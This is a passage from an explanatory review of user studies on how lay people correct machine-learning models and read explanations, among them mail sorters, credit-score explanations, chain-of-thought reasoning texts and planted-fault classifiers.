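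The study can't show whether these 11 pairs improved the sorter. The pairs were filing strangers' mail, often without knowing the background, so the researchers didn't treat the original owners' folders as the right answers. Participants rated their own success at a median of 3 out of 5. Kulesza and colleagues mention a later experiment by Wong and colleagues that used less subjective material. In that experiment, people who gave feature feedback achieved significantly higher accuracy than people who only labelled examples.

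The shares in the table also depend on a few very different sessions. One pair ran into 7 barriers and another into 66, so the second pair counted more than nine times as much. The researchers could count only the difficulties that somebody voiced. The study is good evidence that choosing a word can be a serious obstacle, but it can't establish how many mail users would face that obstacle or how much better a sorter would become if it were removed.

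The six female pairs averaged 14 selection barriers each and the five male pairs 9, a statistically significant difference. But the women had started with less confidence in their computer skills, and people with less confidence generally met more barriers. The women also examined more words and filed fewer messages. Eleven pairs are too few to separate these explanations reliably.

### Deciding that a model is finished

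People who build a model for themselves also have to decide when to stop correcting it. For *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models* (2018), Yang, Suh and colleagues interviewed 14 "non-experts" and 10 professional consultants to such people, and surveyed another 98 non-experts. They defined a non-expert as someone without a degree in machine learning, statistics, mathematics or AI. Most were trained software engineers, and only one of the 98 respondents couldn't program at all. They weren't lay users in the sense used here, but lay users are unlikely to find the same work easier.

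Most of them tried to fix a poor model by adding more data, and if that failed, they tried a more complicated model. None reported ever removing or simplifying a feature. One software engineer spent a week on features, saw no difference and concluded that features were useless. The consultants instead began with a basic model and changed one thing at a time, so that they would know which change had broken it.

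The non-experts usually considered a model finished when its percentage accuracy looked good enough. They didn't mention overfitting, where a model learns patterns that hold only in its training data, and some put their models to use without realizing there might be a problem. A model can score well while using a bad rule, such as sorting birds by the backgrounds of their images.

Stopping early isn't always a mistake. One developer trained a model to recognize household noises, such as the microwave finishing, and it worked only in his own home, which was the only place he needed it. Stopping early causes problems when people use a model on cases unlike the ones they checked.

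The interviewed non-experts trusted their models more than the consultants did. The consultants said clients trusted a model more if they had helped build it. But in the 2020 image-detector experiment, correcting the model lowered people's trust. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the tasks were different and Yang and colleagues relied mainly on what people remembered and reported.

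Yang and colleagues proposed, but didn't test, a tool that would ask people to pick test cases before they train a model. It would warn them about problems such as choosing only positive examples, and would later show how the model did on each case instead of a single percentage.

Novices can learn some of the missing habits quickly. In *What are they not telling me?*, Cinca, Costanza and colleagues (2025) gave 20 volunteers a take-home tutorial in Weka, a program for building models without writing code. The tutorial was meant to take about two hours. The volunteers practised on measurements of flowers and then built a classifier for 10,000 artificially generated shapes. None had hands-on experience of machine learning, but only some were lay users: nine had doctorates, two had backgrounds in data science and two in computer science.

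Thirteen of the 20 volunteers finished everything. Of the other seven, five had trouble with the concepts and two had technical problems. Everyone who answered the question could explain why it is useful to test a model on data it wasn't trained on. In an interview afterwards, the researchers showed the volunteers a large dataset about bicycle hire, and 15 could describe a sound way to build a model from it, including how to choose features and compare algorithms.

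Yet when they had to choose a model, they took the most accurate one. Some wanted to remove unusual cases that lowered the score, although these could be valid. One participant said that trying another algorithm took only a click, so there was little reason to understand any of them.

The volunteers could also see a confusion matrix, a table that shows which classes a model mixes up. With the shapes, it could show that a model often confused triangles with quadrilaterals but always recognized circles. Many found the matrix useful but said it didn't explain why the model went wrong or how to improve it. The students with the mail sorter had a similar complaint in 2011. They knew which messages were in the wrong folder and wanted to know what to change. The study measured what the volunteers understood and whether they could build a model and describe the process, but it didn't measure whether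 they could repair a faulty one.

### From word weights to prompts

With a chatbot, a person can state a correction in plain language without having to find the right bar among thousands. Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024), in *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, watched 16 people use GPT-4 for help with Microsoft PowerPoint and Excel tasks, such as making an animated project timeline. The participants had little or no knowledge of machine learning, but some came from computer science and engineering, so again some may not have been lay users.

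Each person used two assistants. One worked like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. The other, SoftAIBot, looked up relevant passages in the software's documentation and passed them to GPT-4 with the question. After every prompt, SoftAIBot also suggested how to improve it and offered a reworded version that the person could use as is.

In a study by Khurana and colleagues, SoftAIBot gave more accurate and relevant answers than the other assistant, but the participants didn't notice. They used the two assistants in much the same way, and their ratings didn't differ significantly, though with 16 people only a large difference would probably show up. Most struggled to see how the wording of a prompt affected the answer. Participants often followed the assistants' instructions word for word even when these were wrong, and few managed to complete the tasks. The study covered task completion and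 people's opinions of the answers, and nobody in it was trying to change the model.

Noticing the mistake was much harder here than in the mail studies, because someone who needs help with Excel is badly placed to judge advice about it. When a step failed, participants couldn't easily tell whether they or the assistant had made the mistake, because they also had trouble matching correct instructions to what they saw in the software.

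The cause of an error was also less visible with the assistants, which gave an answer without showing what in the prompt had led to it. The mail sorter displayed the word weights it actually used, but people still had trouble choosing a correction. With a chatbot, they have no list of words to search, but they still have to decide what to write. SoftAIBot's suggested prompts resemble the concrete advice that people most often asked for in 2011, but they made little apparent difference. This may be because the suggestions were about how to ask, and a person who hasn't noticed an error has no reason to ask again.

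With plain language, users don't have to decide how far to drag a bar. They can also give a chatbot much of the advice that the algorithms of 2007 couldn't use, such as that mail from the chairman is company news. An ordinary prompt doesn't retrain the model, so it can't move dozens of other messages into the wrong folder, but the correction may also be lost when the conversation ends.

Checking was also more work for people with the software assistants, who had to try the new instructions in PowerPoint or Excel and see what happened, rather than glance down an inbox for highlighted messages.

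GPT-4 is an old model, and its successors probably give fewer wrong instructions for common software. That would help people finish their tasks, but it wouldn't necessarily make them better at catching the remaining errors. Stumpf and colleagues suggested in 2007 that mistakes may become harder to spot as a system gets more accurate, and that people may eventually decide correcting it is no longer worth the effort.

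## Tests of how people read explanations

The students who corrected mail sorters could see the word weights that the sorters used, but most explanations show only one aspect of a model. Anyone who wants to act on such an explanation has to know what it leaves out. An out-of-scope inference is a conclusion that the explanation can't support. Researchers test for these inferences by asking people questions they can't answer from the explanation and checking whether they notice.

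### Three explanations of one credit score

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) uses the example of Alex, who wants a higher limit on his credit card. A neural network gives him a score of 31 based on six facts about his finances, and the company turns down anyone who scores below 50. The researchers give three kinds of local explanation for his score. Apart from the 31 and the 50, the numbers in the examples below are invented.

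Feature importance starts from the score of an average applicant and divides up the difference between that and Alex's. If the average is 46, his chart might amount to this:

$$31 = 46 - 9 - 6 - 4 - 3 + 2 + 5$$

In Alex's chart, the −9 is for his on-time payment rate, the −6 for his number of loans and the +5 for the time since he last applied for credit. The chart shows which facts mattered most to his score and whether each one raised or lowered it, but not what would happen if one of them changed. Alex might think the −6 means he has too few loans, when the model lowered his score because he has too many.

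A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest set of changes that would bring his score to 50. For example, he might need to pay 93% of his bills on time instead of 82%, and wait until 14 months after his last credit application instead of 10. This advice is useful if he follows both parts, but it doesn't rank the causes of his score. It leaves out his number of loans, which lowered the score more than all but one other factor. It also doesn't show whether a fact is helping or hurting him now. He is advised to wait longer after his last application even though the time since then already adds 5 points.

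An individual conditional expectation (ICE) explanation is a curve that plots Alex's score as software varies one fact and keeps the other five at his own values. If the curve for on-time payments rises from 31 at his current 82% to 44 at 93% and 51 at 100%, he can see whether to raise or lower that percentage and by how much. But he can't use the steepness of the curves to rank the facts by importance, because a fact's importance depends on how he compares with the average applicant. If he is average in some respect, that fact may have contributed almost nothing to his score, even if its curve is steep. The curves also describe only Alex, and another applicant's may have different shapes.

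| Question | Feature importance | Counterfactual | ICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which facts mattered most to Alex's score? | Yes | No | No |
| Did this fact raise or lower his score? | Yes | No | No |
| Would increasing it raise his score? | No | No | Yes |
| What could he change to reach 50? | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the three shows whether 31 is the right score for him.

### Easy to read and easy to misread

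*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2025) tested 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom said they knew little or nothing about machine-learning algorithms. Participants read about a home health system that predicted whether someone was at high risk of a disease such as diabetes. The researchers used models simple enough for the explanations to be exactly right, so no misunderstanding could come from a faulty explanation.

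Every participant saw four explanations. One was a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall, which makes it global, unlike Alex's chart. Another was a map of how one person's prediction would change as two measurements varied. The others were a counterfactual and the model itself, written out as an equation or a decision tree. For each explanation, participants answered "true", "false" or "cannot infer" to two statements, one that could be judged from the explanation and one that couldn't.

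When the explanation gave enough information to infer the answer, 85% of people answered correctly with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the bare model. When it didn't, people did best with the counterfactual, but only 39% noticed that they couldn't infer the answer, compared with the third expected from random guessing. People seem to have avoided answering "cannot infer". It was the correct answer to four of the eight questions, and a random guesser would have chosen it 2.7 times on average, but people chose it an average of 1.9 times.

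Participants rated the map and the bar chart as the easiest to understand, and Xuan and colleagues conclude that easier explanations are also more misleading. The evidence is mixed. Participants misread both more often than the counterfactual, which they found harder. But they also found the bare model hard, and in the paper's regression they misread it about as often as the map and bar chart. The test statements also differed between explanations. One statement about the bar chart was that a higher BMI and insulin level would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. The chart doesn't show this, but some participants may have answered from what they knew about diabetes.

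The results on confidence give more reason to doubt that users will notice their own mistakes. With the bar chart and the bare model, people who missed the limits of the explanation were significantly more confident in their answers than people who recognized them. People who were good at reading what an explanation showed were no better than others at noticing what it left out.

### When the answer isn't there

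For the 2026 study, Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people who had no formal training in machine learning and had applied for a credit card. Each looked at Alex's three explanations one at a time and answered the four questions in the table using only the explanation on the screen.

The nine participants were generally right when the explanation contained the answer, but they rarely said so when the answer was missing. All nine ranked the facts by the ICE curves, and one reasoned that the steepest curve must have affected the score most. Seven assumed that the facts in the counterfactual were the most important ones. Four thought the feature-importance chart showed which way a fact should change, including one who took negative contributions to mean that the values were too low. All nine also expected Alex's curves to hold for other applicants.

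They also assumed that they could add up the effects of several changes from the curves. The researchers accept this as a correct reading, but it may not be correct for a neural network. If paying 93% on time would add 13 points and waiting until month 14 would add 4, adding both to the starting 31 gives 48, but the counterfactual gave 50 for the two changes together. The curves can't show such differences because each one varies only one fact.

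The researchers then put all three explanations on one dashboard, which contained the answer to every question, but this didn't reliably help. People tended to pick a favourite explanation and use it for everything. One person had ranked the facts by the ICE curves. The feature-importance chart seemed to match this ranking, which the person took as confirmation that the curves show importance. Another couldn't make sense of the feature-importance chart and relied on ICE alone.

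An ordinary explanation chatbot did little better. A language model identified what the person wanted to know and chose a suitable type of explanation, which conventional software then calculated. People got relevant answers but often kept their misreadings. One participant read about feature importance and still believed that the facts in the counterfactual were the important ones. Another saw a ranking for all applicants and was confused that it differed from the ranking for Alex. The chatbot had answered their questions but hadn't explained why the original explanation couldn't answer them.

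### A chatbot that points out limits

Explanation Navigator adds the missing step. Its design draws on research into how people give up misconceptions, which suggests that it works better to explain why an idea is wrong and supply the right one than to do only one of these. Suppose Alex is looking at an ICE curve and asks which fact hurt his score most. The system then does four things:

1. It works out what he wants to know, which here is a ranking of the facts.
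2. It checks this against stored notes on what an ICE explanation is for, how software produces it and what it can't show.
3. It tells him that the curve can't rank the facts, because it only shows what happens when one of them changes.
4. It shows him a feature-importance chart and explains why that answers his question.

If the explanation on the screen is enough to answer the question, the system answers it directly. Xuan and colleagues checked 100 of the questions people typed and found that the language model had chosen the right tool for 83.

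An online study tested the system with 316 people, 71% of whom reported less than moderate familiarity with AI. About half saw feature-importance charts and the rest saw ICE curves. Within each half, one group got only the explanation and a short note on what it showed, another used a chatbot that stopped after step 3, and a third used the full system. Everyone began with two sample applicants, and people with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each.

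The researchers then took the chatbot away, and everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants. The explanation contained the answers to four of the questions. For the other six, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Share of correct answers | Explanation only | Limits disclosed | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, answerable | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
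| Feature importance, unanswerable | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE, unanswerable | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

On the answerable ICE questions, people who had used the full system scored 13 points higher than people who had seen only the explanation. So the full system hadn't just made people suspicious enough to answer "cannot tell" to everything.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the chatbot's answers, because people with a chatbot were also instructed to find out what the explanation could and couldn't show, and were given suggested questions much like those in the test. They also spent about six minutes longer on the study. The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer, since their users had the same instructions and spent similar amounts of time. Offering a second explanation, on top of disclosing the limits of the first, added 16 points for feature importance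 and 26 for ICE. Xuan and colleagues suggest that people understand the limits of one explanation better when they can contrast it with another. But no group in the trial used a chatbot that offered the second explanation without the disclosure, so the only evidence that a second explanation alone isn't enough comes from the nine interviews.

People who were told only what the feature-importance chart couldn't show rated it as less detailed than did people who saw the same chart without a chatbot. The full system removed this effect.

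The test measured whether people understood an explanation shortly after practising with it. The network was right about 73% of applicants, but nobody had to spot a wrong score or correct the model.

### Important words that look wrong

Even a user who reads an explanation correctly may draw the wrong lesson from it. In *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) trained simple classifiers to tell one-star Amazon reviews from five-star ones, then looked for words whose weights seem backwards. In reviews of car products, "fit" counts towards a bad review, because customers tend to mention fit only when something doesn't fit. "Problems" counts towards a good review. The classifiers did significantly worse without such words, so these weights weren't errors.

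The researchers showed some of these words to 300 crowd workers chosen for their experience with online shopping and reviews rather than for technical background. Without help, the workers did no better than guessing. Half of their answers about whether a word pointed to good or bad reviews were right, and they both got this right and agreed that the classifier should treat the word as strong evidence in only a quarter of cases.

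A pie chart of how many good and bad reviews contained the word led to more correct answers, but people didn't find it significantly more helpful or trustworthy than no help. Sample reviews on their own took longer to use and didn't help people judge the word's direction more accurately. The best results came from combining the pie chart with sample reviews or with typical phrases that contained the word.

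Nobody edited a classifier, but the results suggest a danger for feature feedback. A lay user who sees "problems" listed as a sign of a good review might reasonably delete it and make the model worse. She needs to know why the model associates the word with good reviews, which a list of important words doesn't show.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Readers may be wrong about what led to a given sentence in that reasoning, even though it looks easier to follow than an ICE curve.

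Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested which earlier sentences in a model's reasoning influenced the next one. They took reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for school maths problems, removed one earlier sentence at a time while keeping the others, and had the model write the next sentence again. If its meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced it.

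In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out the weekly total. An earlier sentence, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," influenced the model to write "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader would probably pick a different sentence, which restates the problem, including the 60 metres. But the model writes the same thing without that restatement, perhaps because the distance is also in the problem itself.

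Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions of this kind. They had to pick which one of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one, and could see how the model would have continued without the influential sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Neither a background in science or technology nor familiarity with reasoning text made a significant difference, and slower answers were no more accurate. At least half of the participants agreed on an answer to 25 of the questions, but that answer was right on only 10 of those 25. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's text and 20.9% on Qwen-3's.

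Deleting sentences is an imperfect way to find out what a model relies on. If two sentences supply the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, even if the model uses both. The next sentence can also change without affecting the final answer. The 29% result is discouraging for someone trying to find out why a model keeps making the same mistake, because they need to know which sentence influenced which. Someone who only wants to check the arithmetic doesn't need to know this.

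Sometimes a model's explanation may contain no usable reason. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models trained on maths problems paired with the reasoning for unrelated problems. They still got 82% of problems of a familiar type right, although they never wrote a valid line of argument. According to the paper, useful reasoning may still have happened inside the models, and the experiments didn't test whether the text was a faithful record of it. The training was deliberately unusual, so the result shows that correct answers can come with invalid written reasoning, but not how often this happens in ordinary models.

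People can still look for mistakes in the text itself, and its format seems to affect how well they do. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people solutions by GPT-5 in six formats, some with a planted miscalculation or false premise. People preferred solutions that began with a plan or split the problem into smaller ones, but they were better at finding the errors in plain step-by-step text. With the formats they preferred, they more often judged correct solutions to be wrong, and they reported high trust but little willingness to check.

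This makes it hard to judge a reasoning display by how much people like it. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built one that divides a solution into self-contained steps and lets the user click on a step to see what it depends on. If the user corrects a step, the model keeps the earlier steps and rewrites the rest. Users rated the display significantly more useful and easier to use than ordinary reasoning text, but so far such ratings have poorly predicted how many errors people find. A correction made in this display also changes only that one answer.

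### Is it the reader or the explanation?

Some researchers attribute misreading to the reader. People look for confirmation of what they already think, as some did with the dashboard, and they are good at inventing reasons. Qu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schuff and colleagues highlighted random words in reviews as if those words had decided the prediction. Participants came up with reasons why the words mattered.

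People who know more don't seem to read explanations much better, which suggests that ignorance isn't the main problem. In the 2025 experiment, each step up in education, such as from a bachelor's to a graduate degree, was associated with only 0.17 more correct answers on the four questions that an explanation couldn't settle. Knowledge of machine learning had no significant effect, although few participants had much of it. Xuan and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, which found that data scientists widely misused tools for interpreting models.

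The other possibility is that the explanation leaves out something the reader needs. In the interviews, people mostly understood what was on the screen but made mistakes when they asked for information that wasn't there. The dashboard supplied all the missing answers but didn't correct these mistakes, because people still lacked a statement of what each explanation could show.

Xuan and colleagues combine the two accounts in what they call "leaky explanations". The term comes from software, where a simplification leaks when the user needs to know the details it was meant to hide. An ICE curve works well until Alex tries to get a ranking from it. He then needs to know how the curve was made, and since the screen doesn't show this, he makes a plausible guess.

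This fits the interviews and the trial, but the trial can't show how much of the problem lies with the reader. All the groups saw the same charts during the test, so the chatbots had improved how people read the charts, not the charts themselves. But what people had learned was largely information the charts left out. A trial with the limits printed on the chart, and no practice session, would better separate problems with the reader from problems with the chart. Even after using the full system, people missed the limits in more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

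The evidence suggests that how well people read a model's written reasoning depends more on the text than on the reader. Neither education nor extra time helped the 80 participants in Levy and colleagues' study, but they did nearly twice as well on one model's writing as on the other's.

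## Experiments on finding a model's faults

People can understand an explanation and still not find what is wrong with the model. To test whether explanations help them do so, researchers usually add a fault to a model on purpose, show people its outputs, and record whether they notice the fault. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can check whether people's answers are right, which is rarely possible with a model in everyday use.

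### Wolves in the snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever the picture had snow or a light patch at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

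The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves. Eight were right, but the classifier labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students wrote down whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which showed the patches that had most influenced each prediction, and answered again.

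| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

That is a big change, but no group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students might have spotted the snow on a second look anyway. Both mistakes were also clues to the snow, and the second question prompted everyone to think about what the classifier was using. A user who saw only the eight correct predictions would have had less reason to be suspicious.

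The students weren't lay users either. All of them had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Ribeiro and colleagues chose them because the task requires some familiarity with spurious correlations.

### Judging a model by its labels

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to imagine that they tested products for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, a model's predictions of their breeds, and heat maps, which colour the pixels that mattered most to the prediction. They then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

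One model was sound. The researchers reset the last layer of another to random values and trained a third on random labels. They trained a fourth with each breed shown against a single background, such as beagles in a canyon and pugs on a highway. In the fifth condition, a sound model had to label breeds it had not been trained on.

Participants easily rejected most of the bad models because the labels were wrong. The model trained on random labels got median ratings of 1 or 2, and participants rarely cited the heat maps as a reason for rejecting it or the model with the reset layer.

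The background model was harder to judge. It was tested on dogs in front of the usual backgrounds, where it probably named most breeds correctly, so the heat map was the only real clue to its fault. Most participants said the heat map hadn't highlighted the part of the picture they expected. Yet the model's median ratings with the three kinds of heat map were 2, 2 and 3, and some people still recommended it. With one kind, integrated gradients, the background model's average rating was 3.1 and the sound model's was 2.8. Many participants apparently couldn't decide whether the correct labels or the odd heat maps mattered more.

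More than 80% of the participants, recruited through a university mailing list, had experience with machine learning. They may have relied on the labels because they could recognize a beagle. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would rely on labels in a subject they didn't know. Everyone saw heat maps, so the study can't show whether people would have done worse without them.

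### Not knowing what to look for

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the image. A heat map can highlight the tag only if she happens to open an X-ray that has one.

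X-rays without the tag might still give the engineer a hint. The researchers studied a similar model that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, and compared the heat maps of a flawed version and a sound one on images without tags. For three of the four kinds of heat map, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 on a scale where identical pictures score 1. That is weak similarity by the paper's standard, so the flaw did change the heat maps. But the engineer has only one model, so she can't make this comparison.

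The researchers also tested two other kinds of explanation. The first is a concept score. The user chooses an idea, such as "hospital tag", and collects pictures that contain it, and software calculates how strongly that idea pushes the model towards a particular answer. The second is a list of the training pictures that most influenced a prediction. Concept scores can confirm a suspicion, but somebody has to think of the tag first. Similarly, the list reveals the tag only if the user starts from a picture that contains one.

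In the accompanying user study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5. The researchers warned some of them that the models might rely on spurious signals and didn't warn the others. These were the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
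| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores favored the sound model over the flawed one. People who had the warning but no explanations rated the flawed model higher.

Without a warning, all three explanations lowered the flawed model's median rating from 4 to 3, and Adebayo and colleagues report these drops as statistically significant. The middle of the scale is 3, so people had become less sure of the model but had not rejected it. The paper's conclusion that none of the explanations works when users don't know what to suspect is therefore a little too strong.

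The sample consisted of 51 machine-learning researchers or practitioners, 50 other people with major familiarity, 47 with limited familiarity and 52 with none. The reported ratings combine all four groups, so they don't show how the lay users did.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion. According to its full title, some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. The paper proposes a way to score any type of explanation method on this task. But a method can score well without helping people much. In the 2020 study, one model told birds from dogs by their backgrounds, and its heat maps closely matched what the researchers expected from such a model, with similarities of 0.78 to 0.98. The people who judged the dog-breed model, which had the same kind of flaw, were still unsure about it.

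### Faults an explanation can't display

An explanation can fail to show a fault even when the user is looking in the right place. A heat map shows which pixels mattered, but not which of their properties mattered. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues also trained models to rely on a blurred background, and the heat maps hardly showed it. For the bone-age model, the heat maps' similarity to the expected picture was 0.65 to 0.81 when the planted signal was a tag, but only 0.13 to 0.21 when it was a blur. Concept scores missed the blur too, even when the researchers tested for it. Yet a blurred background is easy to describe in words, which is how people describe a model's failures in Clarify.

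Heat maps also gave false alarms. The researchers counted a model as sound only if adding a tag moved fewer than 10% of other images into the class that went with the tag. The heat maps of sound models still tended to highlight the tag, and their similarity to the picture expected from a model that relied on it ranged from 0.46 to 0.61.

People do much better when an explanation shows the fault as a difference between two pictures of familiar objects. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an agent, here a program that plays a simple two-dimensional game. The agent learned to make coffee from ingredients such as lava and cow's milk in a world that never changed. The researchers then moved, blocked or removed an object so that the agent failed or took a roundabout route.

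Such an agent can learn a world model, which predicts the next scene from the current scene and an action. Singh and colleagues trained a second model that takes an action and the scene that should follow it, and draws the scene that should have come before. If the agent should have gone to the stove but didn't, the user can compare the real kitchen with a picture of the kitchen in which it would have gone there.

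Seventy people recruited through the survey platform Prolific took part. The paper treats them as people without AI expertise but doesn't report what they knew about AI. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of each of four failures. A randomly chosen 37 of them also saw, for each snapshot, the scene that the agent would have needed. To name the cause of a failure, participants picked one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

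| What the researchers changed | Correct with the extra scenes | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved a necessary object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Blocked a necessary object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed a necessary object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The differences were significant in every scenario, and the extra pictures didn't slow people down. People did worst when the missing object wasn't part of the recipe, perhaps because they had no reason to suspect it.

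This is good evidence that an explanation can help people locate a fault, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers had deliberately made the agent unable to cope with change, so its expectations matched the original world and the planted change stood out. They also put the answer on a short list every time, and chose one of the snapshots to show the moment when the agent went wrong, so participants did not have to find that moment themselves.

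People who saw the extra scenes also reported more trust, even though every video showed the agent performing badly. In the wolf experiment, however, explanations reduced trust in a bad classifier. One of the trust questions referred to "the tool", so some participants may have been rating the error report rather than the agent. Singh and colleagues suggest that users who know what the agent expects could change its surroundings to get the behaviour they want. Participants didn't try this, and the agent stayed the same.

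### One case or the whole model

Ten local explanations were enough in the wolf experiment because the classifier used the same clue every time. Many models rely on hundreds of small clues, and one example shows only a few of them.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) studied such a case with 173 crowd workers, but doesn't report how much they knew about machine learning. The workers worked with detectors that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake, and no one had planted a fault in them. One detector was a linear model that gave each word a fixed weight, and it classified 88% of reviews correctly. The other used BERT, a neural language model from Google, and scored 90%. People get only about 60% of these reviews right, so the workers probably had few firm ideas about which words should count.

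A worker first guessed whether the detector had labeled a review genuine or fake. She then had up to three minutes to edit the review to lower the detector's confidence in its answer or, ideally, change the answer. The detector's answer and confidence updated as she typed. She could shorten "My husband and I" to "We", but she couldn't change the review's claims about the hotel, for example by adding that the staff were rude.

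Each worker practised on 20 reviews and was tested on 10 others, with a test review after every two practice reviews. In some groups, highlights in the practice reviews showed which words influenced the detector. The test reviews had no highlights, so workers had to use what they had learned.

Two groups working with BERT saw local explanations, made with either LIME or integrated gradients. For two other groups, the researchers trained a simple linear model to imitate BERT on about 13,700 hotel reviews. The linear model agreed with BERT 88% of the time, and its word weights served as a global explanation. One of these groups saw only highlights based on the weights. The other also saw the 20 words that pointed most strongly to "genuine" and the 20 that pointed most strongly to "fake".

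| Explanation of BERT during practice | Answers switched in practice | Answers switched in the test | BERT's answers guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 12.4% | 57.1% |
| LIME | 14.4% | 7.7% | 56.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 23.6% | 13.6% | 56.6% |
| Imitation model's weights | 32.2% | 21.3% | 60.5% |
| Imitation model's weights and word list | 40.6% | 31.6% | 55.7% |

In the test, only the group with the word list did clearly better than the group with no explanation. Arora and colleagues say the imitation's weights also helped on their own, but in their analysis that result isn't statistically significant at the usual threshold.

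The local explanations failed even though workers paid attention to them. When workers edited a review with LIME highlights, the first word they replaced was among the top fifth of highlighted words 67% of the time. But those edits didn't lower BERT's confidence as much as edits to words highlighted by the other methods.

Workers had trouble applying even exact word weights to new reviews. Those who saw the linear detector's real weights switched 37% of its answers during practice, compared with 8% for workers without them, but in the test the figures were 16% and 15%. A highlight marks a word in the current review that may not appear in the next one. The list gave people words they could remember and use elsewhere, and about one edit in five involved a listed word. No group saw a similar list made from LIME scores, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the imitation model rather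 than from having a list.

This experiment tests whether workers understood the detector, not whether they could repair it, because they changed only the reviews. Someone who gets a fake review past the detector has learned which words affect its answer, but the detector will treat the next review exactly as before. That knowledge would also help people who write fake reviews. To repair the detector, a worker would also have to decide which of its clues were mistakes, and removing a useful clue could make the detector worse, as with "problems" in Qu and colleagues' car-product reviews. The workers also learned only some of the words that mattered, and they got no better at guessing how BERT would judge a whole review, which depends on how all its words combine.

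Local explanations can give a fuller picture of a model if software chooses the examples well. In another experiment in their 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues used a method that picks documents whose explanations cover as many of the model's important words as possible with little repetition. They showed crowd workers two classifiers that distinguished texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. One scored 94% on the newsgroup posts it was built for but only 57% on web pages, because it relied on clues such as the names of people who had posted. The researchers had removed many such clues from the other's training data, and it scored 89% on the posts and 69% on the web pages, so choosing by the scores on the posts would have meant choosing the worse classifier.

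The workers saw the classifiers' explanations side by side, with up to six words from each of up to six documents, and had to choose the classifier that would do better in the real world. Each version of the test had 100 participants. They did well in every version, and best when the method chose the documents and LIME supplied the words. The workers had a basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning. Similar workers later improved the worse classifier by removing words. Those choosing between classifiers had two to compare, which most users don't, and the fault was visible in single words.

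## Experiments with explanations that users can edit

Most people in the fault-finding experiments could only report what was wrong. In explanatory debugging, users correct the model in the same display that explains its predictions. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) turned the 2010 proposal into design principles, built the mail sorter EluciDebug to follow them, and measured how well it sorted after people corrected it.

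In their example, an engineer called Alice wants mail from her colleague Bob sorted into one folder if it mentions hockey, another if it concerns the project they share, and a third otherwise. If she drags one of Bob's hockey messages into the sports folder, the program may associate that folder with Bob rather than with hockey. It would need many more labelled messages from Bob to learn the difference, and the hockey season might be over by then. If Alice can see which words the program uses for the sports folder, she can add "hockey" to them.

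### What an editable explanation needs

Kulesza and colleagues want explanations to be sound (everything in them is true of the model), complete (they include everything the model uses), and short enough not to overwhelm people. These aims conflict. A list of the ten most important words in a 10,000-word classifier is readable but incomplete, and describing a neural network as a simple flowchart is unsound.

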